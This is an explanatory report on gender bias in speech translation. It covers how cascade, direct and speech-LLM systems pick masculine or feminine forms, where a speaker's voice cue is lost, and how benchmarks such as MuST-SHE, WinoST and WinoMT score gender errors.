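# Gender bias in speech translation and the shortage of tests for it

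## How speech translation chooses grammatical gender

Speech translation turns spoken words in one language into text or speech in another. Sometimes the target language requires information that the speaker never stated. The English sentence "I was born in Mumbai" is the same whoever says it, but in Italian a woman says "sono nata a Mumbai" and a man says "sono nato a Mumbai". Standard Italian has no gender-neutral form of the participle, so a translation system has to choose one of the two.

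The example comes from *Gender in Danger?* by Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), who built MuST-SHE, a test of gender translation drawn from recorded talks. Their longer version, "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", shows that neighbouring languages differ in how many words they mark for gender. Italian marks both participles ("nata e cresciuta"). French marks only the first ("née" or "né"), since "j'ai grandi" is the same for everybody. The two French forms sound alike, so the choice shows in a subtitle but can't be heard when a synthetic voice reads the translation.

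Linguists sort languages by how much gender marking they require. Italian, Spanish and French are grammatical gender languages, in which nouns, adjectives, articles and many verb forms change with the gender of the person they describe. English is a notional gender language. According to *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023), it marks gender only in pronouns, in words like "boy" and "girl", and in a few pairs like "waiter" and "waitress". Finnish is nearly genderless and uses one pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she".

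The problem arises when the target language marks gender more than the source language does. Researchers study translation from English into Italian most, but the problem also occurs in translation into English. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, gave DeepL and Google Translate two Finnish sentences that both begin with the gender-neutral pronoun "hän", and got back "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." In Mandarin, the written characters for "he" and "she" differ, but both are pronounced "tā", so a listener has less information about gender than a reader.

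A human interpreter can look at the speaker, ask about their gender, or reword the sentence to avoid specifying it. In Italian, for example, "I am a teacher" can become "insegno" ("I teach"), which is the same for a speaker of any gender. Translation systems mostly just choose a masculine or feminine form.

### Three cases

How much evidence a system has for choosing a gender depends on the sentence. *Addressing Speaker Gender Bias in Large Scale Speech Translation Systems* (Bansal, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) follows the MuST-SHE categories and separates three cases.

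In "She is a doctor", the pronoun gives the doctor's gender, as a name or a word like "mom" would in another sentence, so a masculine translation is a mistake. The sound of the recording adds nothing here and can mislead. If a man is talking about his sister, a system that matched every form to the speaker's voice would wrongly use masculine forms for her.

To translate "I am a teacher" into Spanish, a system must choose between "soy profesor" and "soy profesora", and the English words don't indicate which is right. "Teacher" is a speaker-referring word here because it describes the speaker, is neutral in the source language, and must be masculine or feminine in the target language. A text translator can only guess. A speech translator also has the recording, which includes pitch, resonance and other traits that listeners associate with men or women. The voice is the only evidence of gender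 in the sentence, but whether it should determine the translation is disputed, because it is a poor guide for some transgender people and for children.

When someone else says "There is a doctor", neither the words nor the speaker's voice reveals the doctor's gender, but Italian still requires "un dottore" or "una dottoressa". Because there is no right answer to check against, a test can only count how often a system produces each gender. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports such a count for text, based on the forms language models chose for a person's profession in sentences with no gender cue. Excluding outputs with no detectable gender, Llama 2 and TowerBase chose the masculine about 85% of the time. TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase trained further to follow instructions, used feminine forms more often, in about a quarter of cases. Llama 2 dates from 2023,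 so these figures are better evidence of a masculine bias than of its size in current products.

The masculine default is the tendency to choose masculine forms when gender is unclear, or even when it is clear. When a system translates "There is a doctor", no single masculine translation is an error, but the translations overall are skewed toward masculine forms. With "I am a teacher", a masculine translation is wrong if the speaker is a woman, so the default produces errors, and almost all of them affect women.

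### Where the voice gets lost

To do better than guess the gender of "teacher" in "I am a teacher," a system first needs some information about the voice to reach the part that writes the translation. Speech translation systems have three main designs.

The oldest is the cascade, which first transcribes speech and then translates the transcript. A speech recogniser writes down the English words, a text translator turns them into Italian, and, if the user wants audio, a synthetic voice reads the result. The speaker's voice disappears at the first step, since a transcript of "I was born in Mumbai" looks the same for every speaker. Better recognition is no remedy. Bentivogli and colleagues point out that even a perfect transcript lacks the cue, and that someone has to put it back from outside. In their experiments they did so by attaching a label for the speaker's gender to the front of each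 transcript, which worked because they already had the right label for every speaker. Without a label, a cascade is in the position of a text translator, masculine default included. (With Mandarin speech the guess comes even earlier: the recogniser has to write one character or the other for "tā".)

Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs*, compared 12 cascades with 10 systems of other designs on 16 benchmarks. Cascades were the most reliable overall, though the most recent rivals matched or beat them in various settings. The comparison left out models of 32 billion parameters or more, so it provides little evidence about the largest commercial systems. Still, a developer who chooses a system for its general translation quality may well end up with a cascade, the one design that cannot use the speaker's voice at all.

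A direct system translates audio without first transcribing it. An encoder converts the recording into a long sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that represent successive stretches of sound. A decoder then writes the translation piece by piece, using those vectors and what it has already written. The vectors can preserve information about pitch and resonance that a transcript would lose.

Vocal cues to a speaker's gender can reach a direct system and still make no difference to the translation because of the system's training data. A direct system learns from recordings paired with translations, and human translations of speech are scarce, so developers often use a text translator to produce them. Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft trained their system on roughly 75,000 hours of English speech with translations from the company's own text service, which had no access to the voices. When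 a woman had said "I am a teacher", the service tended to supply the masculine Spanish "profesor", and the speech model learned from her recording paired with that translation.

The same team then tried to correct this bias. They had GPT-4 rewrite translations for two million utterances so that the forms agreed with the speaker's gender, and trained the model further on a mix of these and ordinary examples. For Spanish words referring to the speaker, the share of correct forms where the feminine was required rose from 10% to 87%, counting only the words that could be scored. Where the masculine was required, it fell only slightly, from 99% to 97%. This strongly suggests that the audio already contained the information and that earlier training had led the model to ignore it. But the new data may not account for all of the improvement, because the team also added a training objective that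 pushed the encoder to represent the speaker's gender.

The decoder also influences the choice of gender. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) cut the decoder off from the audio in a set of direct systems and found that it strongly preferred masculine forms. When they restored the audio, the speaker's voice could override that preference.

Many newer direct systems combine a ready-made speech encoder, trained on audio, with a ready-made translation model, trained on text. An adapter between them maps the encoder's output into the text model's input space, usually shortening it. Information about the speaker's voice can also be lost at this step. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to predict a speaker's gender from the vectors before and after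 the adapter. For one such system, ZeroSwot, the classifier scored about 90 out of 100 before the adapter and about 61 after it, where guessing would give roughly 50. A plausible explanation is that the text model's input space was learned from written words, which have no pitch, so training an adapter to match that space does little to make it preserve pitch.

The newest design, the SpeechLLM, also has an adapter. It is a large language model that takes audio as input through a speech encoder. The encoder processes the recording, the adapter passes the result to the language model, and the language model follows a written instruction, such as "translate into Italian", to write the translation. SpeechLLM adapters are expected to lose information about the speaker's voice in the same way, but Fucci and colleagues did not test any. Preserving that information would not be enough to prevent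 stereotyped answers. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) asked five models that take in audio directly to name a speaker's gender, and all five changed their answers according to the stereotype associated with the topic, even though the voice stayed the same.

### What counts as bias, and whom it hurts

Tests of gender bias in speech translation measure two different things, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

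A test of gender forms checks whether the translation gives particular words the right gender and whether mistakes lean one way. Mistakes show bias if nearly all of them turn women into men, or if they follow stereotypes, such as making doctors male and nurses female. Evenly scattered mistakes are a sign of poor translation instead.

The other is the quality of the whole translation, compared between groups of speakers. A system may misrecognise more of what women say, or of what men say, and so translate one group worse even in sentences where no word needs a gender. Papi and colleagues express the difference as a percentage:

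Δ = 100 × (Q_male − Q_female) / Q_male

Q is the average translation quality score for speakers of each gender. The scores come from quality estimation, which rates translations automatically without a human reference. If men's speech scored 80 and women's 76, the gap would be 5%. A gap of zero means equal quality, and a negative gap means women get better translations.

Results from Fucci and colleagues show that quality scores can fail to reflect large differences in gender accuracy. On sentences in which speakers refer to themselves, ZeroSwot's average quality score was slightly higher for women than for men, 84.4 against 83.5 (on a metric that does use reference translations). Yet it gave the correct gender to only 51% of the scorable words about women, against 75% for men. The women and men in that test spoke different sentences, so the one-point difference in quality means little. But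 the score did not reflect the gender errors, because one wrong vowel at the end of a participle hardly changes the score for a whole sentence, even if the speaker minds that error most.

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm concerns how a group appears in the output, such as when masculine forms hide women or when women appear as nurses but never as doctors. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) describes the second harm, unequal service, as failing users who need a different form from the system's default. Savoldi and colleagues note that correct feminine translations take extra revision and cost more money. The two harms don't correspond exactly to the two measurements. A single masculine "sono nato" in a woman's subtitles misrepresents her and also leaves her with a correction to make.

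In live translation, speakers often have no chance to correct a wrong gender. A woman using it often doesn't understand the target language, so she can't tell that the system has used masculine forms for her, and her listener can't tell that she didn't choose them. Live translation is now an ordinary phone feature. Kapur (2026), in *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android*, reports that Google's version covers more than 70 languages and that over a third of sessions last longer than five minutes. In December 2026, McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*, reported that a newer model was coming to Google Translate and the video-call service Meet.

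## Why most bias tests are for text

Researchers have built far fewer gender bias tests for speech translation than for text translation. The clearest count comes from Savoldi and colleagues, who reviewed 133 papers on gender in automatic translation. Of those, 123 deal only with text, seven with speech translation and one with translation guided by images. (The three figures leave two papers unplaced.)

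The count of seven speech papers is probably too low. The review relies almost entirely on the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in computational linguistics, but speech researchers also publish elsewhere. The search also ended in December 2024, just before several new papers appeared. In January 2025 Bansal and colleagues knew of no earlier study of gender bias in large direct systems, and the papers by Fucci and Conti and their colleagues followed that year. Even if the true number of speech papers were three times as high, text papers would outnumber them by almost six to one.

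Savoldi and colleagues point out that text studies, including the earliest, often examine written versions of spoken language, because people refer to themselves so much when they speak.

Translation also seems to be a minor topic among researchers who study fairness in speech technology. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 400 studies published before June 2026. It excludes text-only work, so it can't compare the amount of research on text and speech, but "speech translation" was among its search terms. One of its tables lists ways in which speech technology can cause people to lose services, jobs, money or safety. The examples come from transcription, voice assistants, automated speaking tests, voice authentication and voice cloning. None comes from translation, though a table of examples is weaker evidence than a count.

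### The tests that exist

Savoldi and colleagues list 11 popular benchmarks for gender bias in translation. Only MuST-SHE, which is drawn from recorded talks, comes with audio. Their list omits a second speech test, WinoST. Costa-jussà, Basta and Gállego (2020) introduced it in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation*, replacing the written sentences of a text test, WinoMT, with a voice professional's recordings.

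The text tests are more varied. Multilingual HolisticBias (2023) consists of sentences about people, such as "I love being a disabled veteran", with masculine and feminine translations where a language needs both. Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* that it has 325 sentences in 55 languages, while Savoldi and colleagues report 50 language pairs. Tan and colleagues then built a much larger successor. GeNTE (2023) uses English and Italian sentences from the European Parliament to test whether systems can avoid gendered forms when the gender is unknown. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) uses English sentences that never reveal anyone's gender, such as "The clever assistant finished the work", to test which gender a system uses in its translation.

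*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) presents two test sets involving Basque, which has no grammatical gender. WinoMTeus adapts WinoMT for translation out of Basque. FLORES+Gender has masculine and feminine versions of the same sentences, to test whether a system translates one version into Basque better than the other.

| Test | Year | Input | Languages | Size |
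|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT | 2019 | Text | English into 8 languages | 3,888 sentences |
| Multilingual HolisticBias | 2023 | Text | 55 languages | 325 sentences |
| Massive Multilingual HolisticBias | 2025 | Text | 8 languages | About 6 million sentences |
| GENDEROUS | 2025 | Text | English into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch | 510 sentences |
| WinoMTeus | 2026 | Text | Basque into Spanish and French | 1,827 sentences |
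| FLORES+Gender | 2026 | Text | Spanish and English into Basque | 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences |
| MuST-SHE | 2020 | Speech | English into Italian, French and Spanish | 2,136 segments for Italian and French |
| WinoST | 2020 | Speech | English into many languages | 3,888 recordings, about 6 hours |

Comparing datasets by size overstates the difference between text and speech tests. Massive Multilingual HolisticBias has millions of sentences because a computer combined 28 sentence patterns with 514 descriptions and 60 noun forms. MuST-SHE has about two thousand segments, but they come from 273 people speaking in their own words. The speech test WinoST is exactly as large as the text test WinoMT.

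Researchers have little choice of tests for speech. Both speech tests in the table start from English, and in WinoST the words always indicate the gender. Its creators, Costa-jussà and colleagues, note that it does not cover bias related to the speaker's voice. MuST-SHE is therefore the only established translation test in which the voice can determine the right answer. Researchers still depend on it six years after its release. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026), for example, reuses it to check whether automatic quality scores respond to speaker gender.

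Newer spoken tests of gender bias often use tasks other than translation. Liu and colleagues asked models to name the speaker's gender, and *When Voice Matters* (2025) is a study of how one SpeechLLM answers multiple-choice questions spoken in male and female voices. For a broad evaluation of speech translation in 2025, Papi and colleagues assembled 16 benchmarks. Only two of them measure gender bias, and only WinoST was designed for that. The other, FLEURS, is a general collection of read speech whose makers balanced male and female speakers where they could.

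### How WinoMT works

A text test can take little work to build. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) made WinoMT without writing any sentences, by combining two English sets, Winogender and WinoBias. Other researchers had made those sets to test whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to.

Each test sentence mentions two people and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives this example: "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." "She" refers to the developer, so a Spanish translation should use the feminine form of "developer." The sentence doesn't reveal the designer's gender, and the test doesn't check how that word is translated.

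The pronoun marks the scored person as male in a little over 1,820 of the 3,888 sentences, female in about as many, and neutral in the other 240. The person's gender matches an occupational stereotype in 1,584 sentences, such as those with a female nurse, and goes against one in another 1,584, such as those with a female doctor. The remaining 720 have no stereotype label. The stereotypes come from US employment statistics.

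Stanovsky and colleagues work through the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." The pronoun "her" refers to the doctor, so the answer key has "doctor" as feminine. Suppose a system's Spanish translation begins "El doctor le pidió a la enfermera" ("The doctor asked the nurse"). The scoring then takes three steps:

1. An alignment program matches the English words with their Spanish counterparts. It learns the likely matches from the whole batch of translations, and here it pairs "the doctor" with "el doctor".
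2. A morphological analyser, software that identifies the grammatical features of a word, labels "el doctor" as masculine.
3. The scoring program compares this label with the answer key. The key has feminine, so the translation is wrong. "La doctora" would have been right.

The mistake changes the meaning, because Spanish "le" can refer to a man or a woman and nothing else in the translation shows that the doctor is a woman. But WinoMT scores only the gender of the noun. In another of the paper's examples, Google Translate translated a female baker as "el panadero" but used "ella" ("she") later in the same sentence, and WinoMT still counts this as an error.

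None of this requires anyone to write a correct translation. To add a target language, a researcher needs only a program that can recognise gender in it. They can then test any number of systems with the same English sentences.

Automatic scoring makes mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues had two native speakers label each of 100 translations for every system and language. The program agreed with them 87% of the time, close to the 90% at which people agreed with each other. Some of its errors come from spelling. In Hebrew, the masculine and feminine words for "baker" look identical without vowel marks, and French and Italian shorten both masculine and feminine articles to "l'". Others come from vocabulary. Spanish "sastre" ("tailor") has no feminine form, so a system can't produce one.

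### The three scores

WinoMT produces three numbers for each system and language. Accuracy is the percentage of scored people who get the right gender. The other two, Delta G and Delta S, show which way the errors lean:

ΔG = F1_masculine − F1_feminine

ΔS = Accuracy_stereotypical − Accuracy_anti-stereotypical

F1 combines precision and recall. For masculine forms, recall is the share of men the system translates with masculine forms, and precision is the share of its masculine translations that refer to men. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a system needs both to be high to score well. If only recall counted, a system could get a perfect masculine score by using masculine forms for everyone.

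In an invented example, a system translates 100 sentences, 50 about men and 50 about women. It uses masculine forms for 45 of the men and 30 of the women, and feminine forms for the rest, so its accuracy is 65%. For masculine forms, recall is 90% and precision is 60% (45 of 75), which gives an F1 of 72. For feminine forms, recall is 40% and precision is 80% (20 of 25), which gives an F1 of about 53. ΔG is therefore about 19 points in favour of men. If the system gets 80% of the stereotypical sentences right and 50% of the others, ΔS is 30.

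Both differences should ideally be zero. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that a large negative value is as undesirable as a large positive one, since it indicates a lean towards feminine or anti-stereotypical translations.

Two results from 2019 show why no single score is enough. Microsoft Translator's German translations had an accuracy of 74.1% and a ΔG of zero, so it did equally well for men and women overall. But its ΔS was 30.2, meaning it did much better when people had jobs stereotypical for their gender. SYSTRAN, another commercial system, had the opposite problem in Arabic, with a ΔS of only 5.3 and a ΔG of 49.4. It probably chose masculine forms so often that a woman's occupation made little difference. Both systems are too old to represent current products.

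Papers define ΔS differently, so comparing their results needs some care. Stanovsky and colleagues describe it as a difference in F1, while Costa-jussà and colleagues, in their WinoST paper, describe it as a difference in accuracy, as in the formula above. The two definitions can give different numbers for the same translations.

WinoMT's main weakness is its sentences. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that artificial examples may introduce biases of their own, and that developers could easily tune a system to a set of this size. Savoldi and colleagues add that some of the sentences can be read in more than one way. When Murillo and colleagues adapted WinoMT for Basque, they had to fix grammatical errors, logical errors and unnatural phrasing.

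Even so, adapting the test took few resources. GPT-4o produced the first Basque version, and the researchers corrected it and replaced details like currencies and emergency numbers. Basque pronouns don't show gender, so English sentences that differed only in "he" and "she" became duplicates, which is why the Basque set is less than half the size of the original. The Basque set also has no right answers, so the researchers compared each system's choices with employment statistics for the Basque Country.

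Massive Multilingual HolisticBias relies even more on recombining pieces of text. Linguists translated patterns such as "I love being a {descriptor} {noun}" once for each gender, and translated the descriptors separately. A program then filled the gaps to produce Spanish sentences such as "Amo ser una amiga trabajadora" and "Amo ser un amigo trabajador" ("I love being a working-class friend", said by a woman and by a man). Recorded speech is much harder to assemble this way, because a word cut from one recording rarely fits the rhythm and pitch of another.

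Some text tests do take a lot of work. Hackenbuchner and colleagues labelled the gender in every translation by hand, a total of 8,160 labels for 510 sentences, four languages and four systems.

### Why speech has fewer tests

The best-documented reason is a shortage of suitable recordings. Papi and colleagues report that most speech benchmarks have no reference translations. Bentivogli and colleagues built MuST-SHE from MuST-C, a collection of TED talks that was then the largest free multilingual corpus for speech translation. They treated gender as only male or female, citing the scarcity of data. The shortage has eased little for some purposes. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* mentions only one speech translation dataset with quality scores from human judges, a 2026 set of about 5,560 segments from conference talks.

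This explains the lack of tests like MuST-SHE better than the lack of tests like WinoST, which needs no reference translations. A test of the voice also requires knowing each speaker's gender, ideally because the speaker stated it. Probably few translated speech corpora include such statements, but that is an inference, not a published count.

Speech tests also take more work than text tests. For MuST-SHE, one linguist annotated the whole set and a second independently repeated part of the work. The team also checked every audio segment by hand because the recordings and text didn't always line up. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data is easier to produce than natural data, and WinoST required about six hours of audio from a single American woman. But one voice can't show whether a system treats voices differently. Using 20 speakers for the same sentences would require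 nearly 78,000 recordings and about 120 hours of audio, while the text version would stay the same size. How much this extra work has deterred researchers can only be inferred.

Synthetic voices could remove most of that expense, but they would make the tests somewhat less reliable. Lin and colleagues warn that software that converts one kind of voice to another changes more than the intended trait and leaves detectable traces in the sound. A system might respond to those traces instead of to gender.

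Licences restrict what researchers can do with existing recordings. TED holds the copyright in its talks, according to FBK's page for *MuST-Cinema*, a subtitle corpus made from MuST-C. MuST-SHE's licence forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions, so another team couldn't simply extend it and publish the result. Nine of the 16 benchmarks in the suite by Papi and colleagues also exclude commercial use. Access can end altogether. LIUM, a computer science laboratory in Le Mans, stopped offering downloads of its second TED speech corpus on 27 August 2025 and gave no reason on the corpus page.

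Privacy is a plausible reason, though it has less direct evidence. A researcher can delete a name from a sentence, but Lin and colleagues explain that a recording mixes the words with the speaker's identity, accent and emotion, and that nobody can cleanly remove one of these and keep the rest. The WinoST licence reflects a related worry by prohibiting any use of the recordings to imitate the speaker's voice. There is little evidence of how many planned tests these restrictions have prevented.

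Research on gender bias in translation concentrates on English. Savoldi and colleagues found English–German in 58 of their 133 papers, English–French in 47 and English–Spanish in 46, while most other pairs appeared once or twice. Murillo and colleagues likewise note that most resources for measuring bias were designed for English. This focus explains why no speech test starts from Basque or Finnish, but not why English speech tests are scarce, since English has the most recordings and gets the most attention.

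Researchers may also have assumed that the bias arises in the text component, so a text test would be enough. This is nearly true for a cascade, because researchers can run WinoMT on its text translator alone. Cascades still produced the best translations in 2020, according to Bentivogli and colleagues, so researchers had less reason to study how systems used the voice. The assumption is false for direct systems, in which the voice can change the gender of a word. It is a guess that this assumption held back work on speech tests, but it fits the dates, since most studies of voice came after direct systems and SpeechLLMs had improved.

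Limited interest may also be a reason. A 2024 workshop invited researchers to test their systems on Multilingual HolisticBias in 26 languages. The test was already built and the evaluation was automatic, but only one team took part, according to Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2024) in *Overview of the Shared Task on Machine Translation Gender Bias Evaluation*.

### Accent, race and age

Most evidence of bias in speech systems for traits other than gender comes from transcription. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which speech recognisers made more errors for speakers of African American English and regional dialects, for second-language speakers in automatically scored job interviews, and for doctors with accents who dictated medical notes. Their examples for age include voice authentication, which becomes less accurate as a customer's voice changes over the years.

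Translation research has little comparable work. Only five of the 133 papers reviewed by Savoldi and colleagues consider how gender interacts with another trait, such as sexual orientation. *When Voice Matters* does not cover race, age or accent, but the suite by Papi and colleagues includes two collections of accented speech.

A cascade passes its transcription errors on to its translator, so groups that speech recognisers transcribe less accurately probably get worse translations too. Standard transcription error rates don't measure how much worse, because they count every wrong word equally. Dropping "the" may leave the Italian translation unchanged, while transcribing "can't" as "can" reverses the meaning.

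## Tests built from recorded talks

MuST-SHE consists of sentences that people said on stage in TED talks. Bentivogli and colleagues saw problems with both kinds of test material in use before 2020. Artificial sentences like those in WinoMT vary so little that they can give a distorted picture of bias. Ordinary conversation is more realistic, but its gendered words are few and scattered. The team therefore searched MuST-C, a collection of TED talks, for sentences with such words. Every item in MuST-C combines audio, an English transcript and a human translation.

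### Finding and pairing the sentences

The team first read 2,500 randomly chosen sentence pairs to see how the translations expressed gender. They then turned the rules of gender agreement into search patterns for each language. For instance, an Italian pattern might look for "sono" followed by a word ending in "-ata", which would find "sono nata". To catch a wider range of words, they added 50 adjectives that describe people in each target language and more than 1,000 English occupation names.

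Searches like this return many unsuitable sentences, so people checked the results and kept only those in which a neutral English word had become masculine or feminine. They also chose sentences to give about equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms, and of male and female speakers. This took some care because men gave most of the talks. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) reports 1,569 talks by men and 725 by women in the Italian and French parts of MuST-C.

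The team then wrote a second, deliberately wrong version of every translation. A man in one talk says "I myself was one of them", and the correct Italian is "Io stesso ero uno di loro". The wrong version, "Io stessa ero una di loro", swaps the gender of both marked words. Each item contains a contrastive pair, two translations that differ only in gender. When a second linguist wrote the swaps independently, about 11% differed from the first linguist's, and every difference was an oversight.

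The 2020 version has 2,136 items, 1,062 for Italian and 1,074 for French. Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), the Italian research institute where the team works, has since added Spanish and revised the set several times. It now has 3,367 items from 295 speakers, with 1,164 for Spanish, 1,108 for French and 1,095 for Italian. The three languages share 1,040 English segments, so researchers can compare how a system translates the same segment into each. Scores from different versions are not strictly comparable.

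### Two categories

Bentivogli and colleagues divide the sentences according to where a system could find the gender.

In Category 1, only the voice indicates the speaker's gender, as in "I myself was one of them". Words that refer to the speaker in these sentences nearly always come with a first-person pronoun such as "I" or "my". Bansal and colleagues found one in 97.8% of the Category 1 sentences they used to tune their system.

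In Category 2, the words indicate the gender. A woman in one talk describes the inventor Dean Kamen as "one of the great DIY innovators" and continues with "His technology". The name and the pronoun both indicate a man, so the Italian needs the masculine "uno dei più grandi innovatori". In about half of the Category 2 sentences, the speaker's gender differs from that of the person described, so a system that chooses gender only from the speaker's voice does badly.

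To score Category 1, the team needed to know which forms each speaker would want. FBK's *Annotation of MuST-C talks with speakers' gender information* explains that people labelled all 2,545 talks by hand, using the pronouns in each speaker's public TED profile rather than the recordings. Gaido and colleagues argue against labelling speakers automatically by pitch, because this confuses women with children and can misgender transgender speakers. A woman with a deep voice therefore counts as a woman in MuST-SHE, and a system that gives her masculine forms loses points.

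### Scoring with BLEU

The first scoring method uses BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. BLEU counts how many words and short word sequences in a system's translation also appear in a reference translation, and turns the result into a score from 0 to 100. Bentivogli and colleagues compute it twice for the same output:

D = BLEU_correct − BLEU_swapped

The first term compares the output with the correct references and the second with the gender-swapped ones. Since the two sets of references differ only in their gendered words, a positive D means the system used the right gender more often than the wrong one. The team then compares D for sentences that need feminine forms with D for those that need masculine forms. If D is much lower for the feminine group, the system favors masculine forms.

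The differences are tiny. The test has about 2,000 gender-marked words per language among some 30,000 in total, so even a large change in how a system handles gender barely changes the score. In 2020, a direct system and a cascade had the same D (1.8 points for Italian and 2.1 for French), although they behaved very differently on words about the speaker.

So the team also checked, for each gender-marked word in the references, whether the system had produced the correct form and, separately, whether it had produced the swapped form. This is much more sensitive, but the share of correct words still mixes two kinds of failure. If the reference has "stata" and the system writes "andata", a different verb with the right feminine ending, it gets no credit, just as if it had written the masculine "stato".

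### Coverage and gender accuracy

Gaido and colleagues separated the two failures, and most later work uses their method. Let N be the number of annotated words, C the number that the system produces in the correct gender, and W the number that it produces in the wrong gender. Then:

Coverage = (C + W) / N

Gender accuracy = C / (C + W)

Suppose the references contain 100 annotated words. A system produces 60 of them, 45 with the correct gender and 15 with the wrong one. Its coverage is 60% and its gender accuracy is 45 out of 60, or 75%. The other 40 words don't affect the accuracy. The system may have mistranslated them, used a synonym, or phrased the sentence in a way that needs no gender.

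An overall accuracy near 50% is hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 100 gendered words, of which 50 should be feminine and 50 masculine, and a system translates 30 from each group but makes them all masculine. It gets the 30 masculine words right and the 30 feminine words wrong, so its accuracy on the 60 words it translated is 50%. A system that chose genders at random would also score about 50%, but without favouring either gender.

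A text translator tested by Gaido and colleagues had an overall accuracy of 51% for Italian and 52% for French on Category 1 sentences. But it got only 16% of the feminine words right in each language, compared with 88% and 90% of the masculine words. The average hides this masculine default, so a study that reports only overall accuracy on MuST-SHE gives very little information about bias.

### The 2020 comparison

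Bentivogli and colleagues used the test to find out whether direct systems use the speaker's voice at all. They compared a direct system with two cascades, an ordinary one and one that received each transcript labelled with the speaker's gender.

The ordinary cascade translated better overall, with BLEU scores of 24.1 for Italian and 32.2 for French, against 21.5 and 27.9 for the direct system. Its text translator was trained on 70 million sentence pairs for Italian and 120 million for French, far more than the direct system had. The ranking changed on Category 1. The table gives the percentage of annotated words that each system produced in the right and the wrong gender. The remaining words appeared in neither form.

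| System | Target language | Feminine words, right gender | Feminine words, wrong gender | Masculine words, right gender | Masculine words, wrong gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Italian | 26.7 | 27.2 | 46.3 | 6.8 |
| Cascade | Italian | 15.9 | 34.5 | 40.0 | 12.0 |
| Cascade with label | Italian | 43.0 | 10.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 |
| Direct | French | 25.4 | 29.5 | 48.0 | 7.7 |
| Cascade | French | 20.4 | 37.5 | 49.1 | 13.0 |
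| Cascade with label | French | 53.7 | 7.0 | 55.4 | 4.3 |

Converted to the later measure, the results for Italian feminine words show a gender accuracy of roughly 50% for the direct system, 32% for the cascade and 81% for the cascade with labels. The direct system was using some information in the recordings, but it still gave women masculine forms about half the time.

Category 2 supports this reading. There the gender is clear from the words but not from the voice, and the direct system did worse than the cascade, producing 41% of the Italian feminine words correctly compared with 49%. If the direct system had simply been better at feminine grammar, it should have been ahead in both categories. The labels lowered the cascade's Category 2 score slightly, from 49% to 47%. A plausible cause is that the label describes the speaker even when the sentence is about someone else.

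These systems are six years old, and the comparison matters now mainly as the first evidence that a translation system can pick up gender from a voice. It did not show whether direct systems would keep that ability as they improved. Later the same year, Gaido and colleagues tested a stronger direct system. To improve its translations, they had trained it to imitate the word choices of a text translator, a technique called knowledge distillation. After that stage, its accuracy on feminine Italian words referring to the speaker was 21%. Further training on human translations raised this only to 34%, well below the roughly 50% of the weaker system from a few months before. The text translator had passed on its masculine default, as Microsoft's service later did.

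The team got much better results by training separate models for women and men, each on recordings of speakers of that gender. Feminine accuracy for Italian rose to 80% and masculine accuracy to about 95%. But choosing the right model requires knowing the speaker's gender in advance. Bansal and colleagues later used the same two measures to show that a single system could learn the distinction from the audio.

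### Which words go wrong

A single accuracy figure gives "a", "tired" and "professor" equal weight. In *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022) added part-of-speech labels to MuST-SHE to see whether gender errors are more common in some kinds of word than in others. Six annotators labelled 6,031 gender-marked words in the three languages.

The main comparison is between two direct systems trained on the same data. One builds its translations from common word fragments and the other letter by letter. The table gives the lowest and highest gender accuracy across both systems and all three languages, for Categories 1 and 2 together.

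| Kind of word | Feminine accuracy (%) | Masculine accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 16.4–37.4 | 89.0–95.3 |
| Verbs | 44.4–68.4 | 75.0–93.8 |
| Descriptive adjectives | 50.6–70.6 | 76.7–84.5 |
| Articles | 47.2–53.5 | 68.4–76.8 |

Systems perform by far the worst on nouns. About 70% of the nouns in the test are occupations, so stereotypes about who does which job are a likely cause. Rarity is a less convincing explanation, since feminine nouns were not consistently the scarcest feminine words in the test and did not have the lowest ratio of feminine to masculine forms in the training data.

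A woman who says she is tired, or that she grew up in Lagos, is more likely to be translated with the correct feminine forms than one who says she is an engineer. Tests like WinoMT, which score only occupations, therefore measure bias where it is probably greatest.

The study also had a third system, trained on far more data, which translated much better overall than the other two. As with distillation, better overall translation did not bring greater accuracy on feminine words. In Italian, the third system had a BLEU score of 27.5, compared with 20.7 for the letter-by-letter system, but it got 52% of feminine words right, compared with 57%. The two systems were level on feminine words in Spanish, and the letter-by-letter system was half a point ahead in French.

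The team also marked agreement chains, groups of words that grammar requires to have the same gender. In the Spanish "la primera reina musulmana" ("the first Muslim queen"), all four words have to be feminine. The two smaller systems almost never mixed genders within a chain. Of the Spanish chains that should have been feminine, the system that used word fragments made 34% entirely feminine, 64% entirely masculine, and under 2% mixed.

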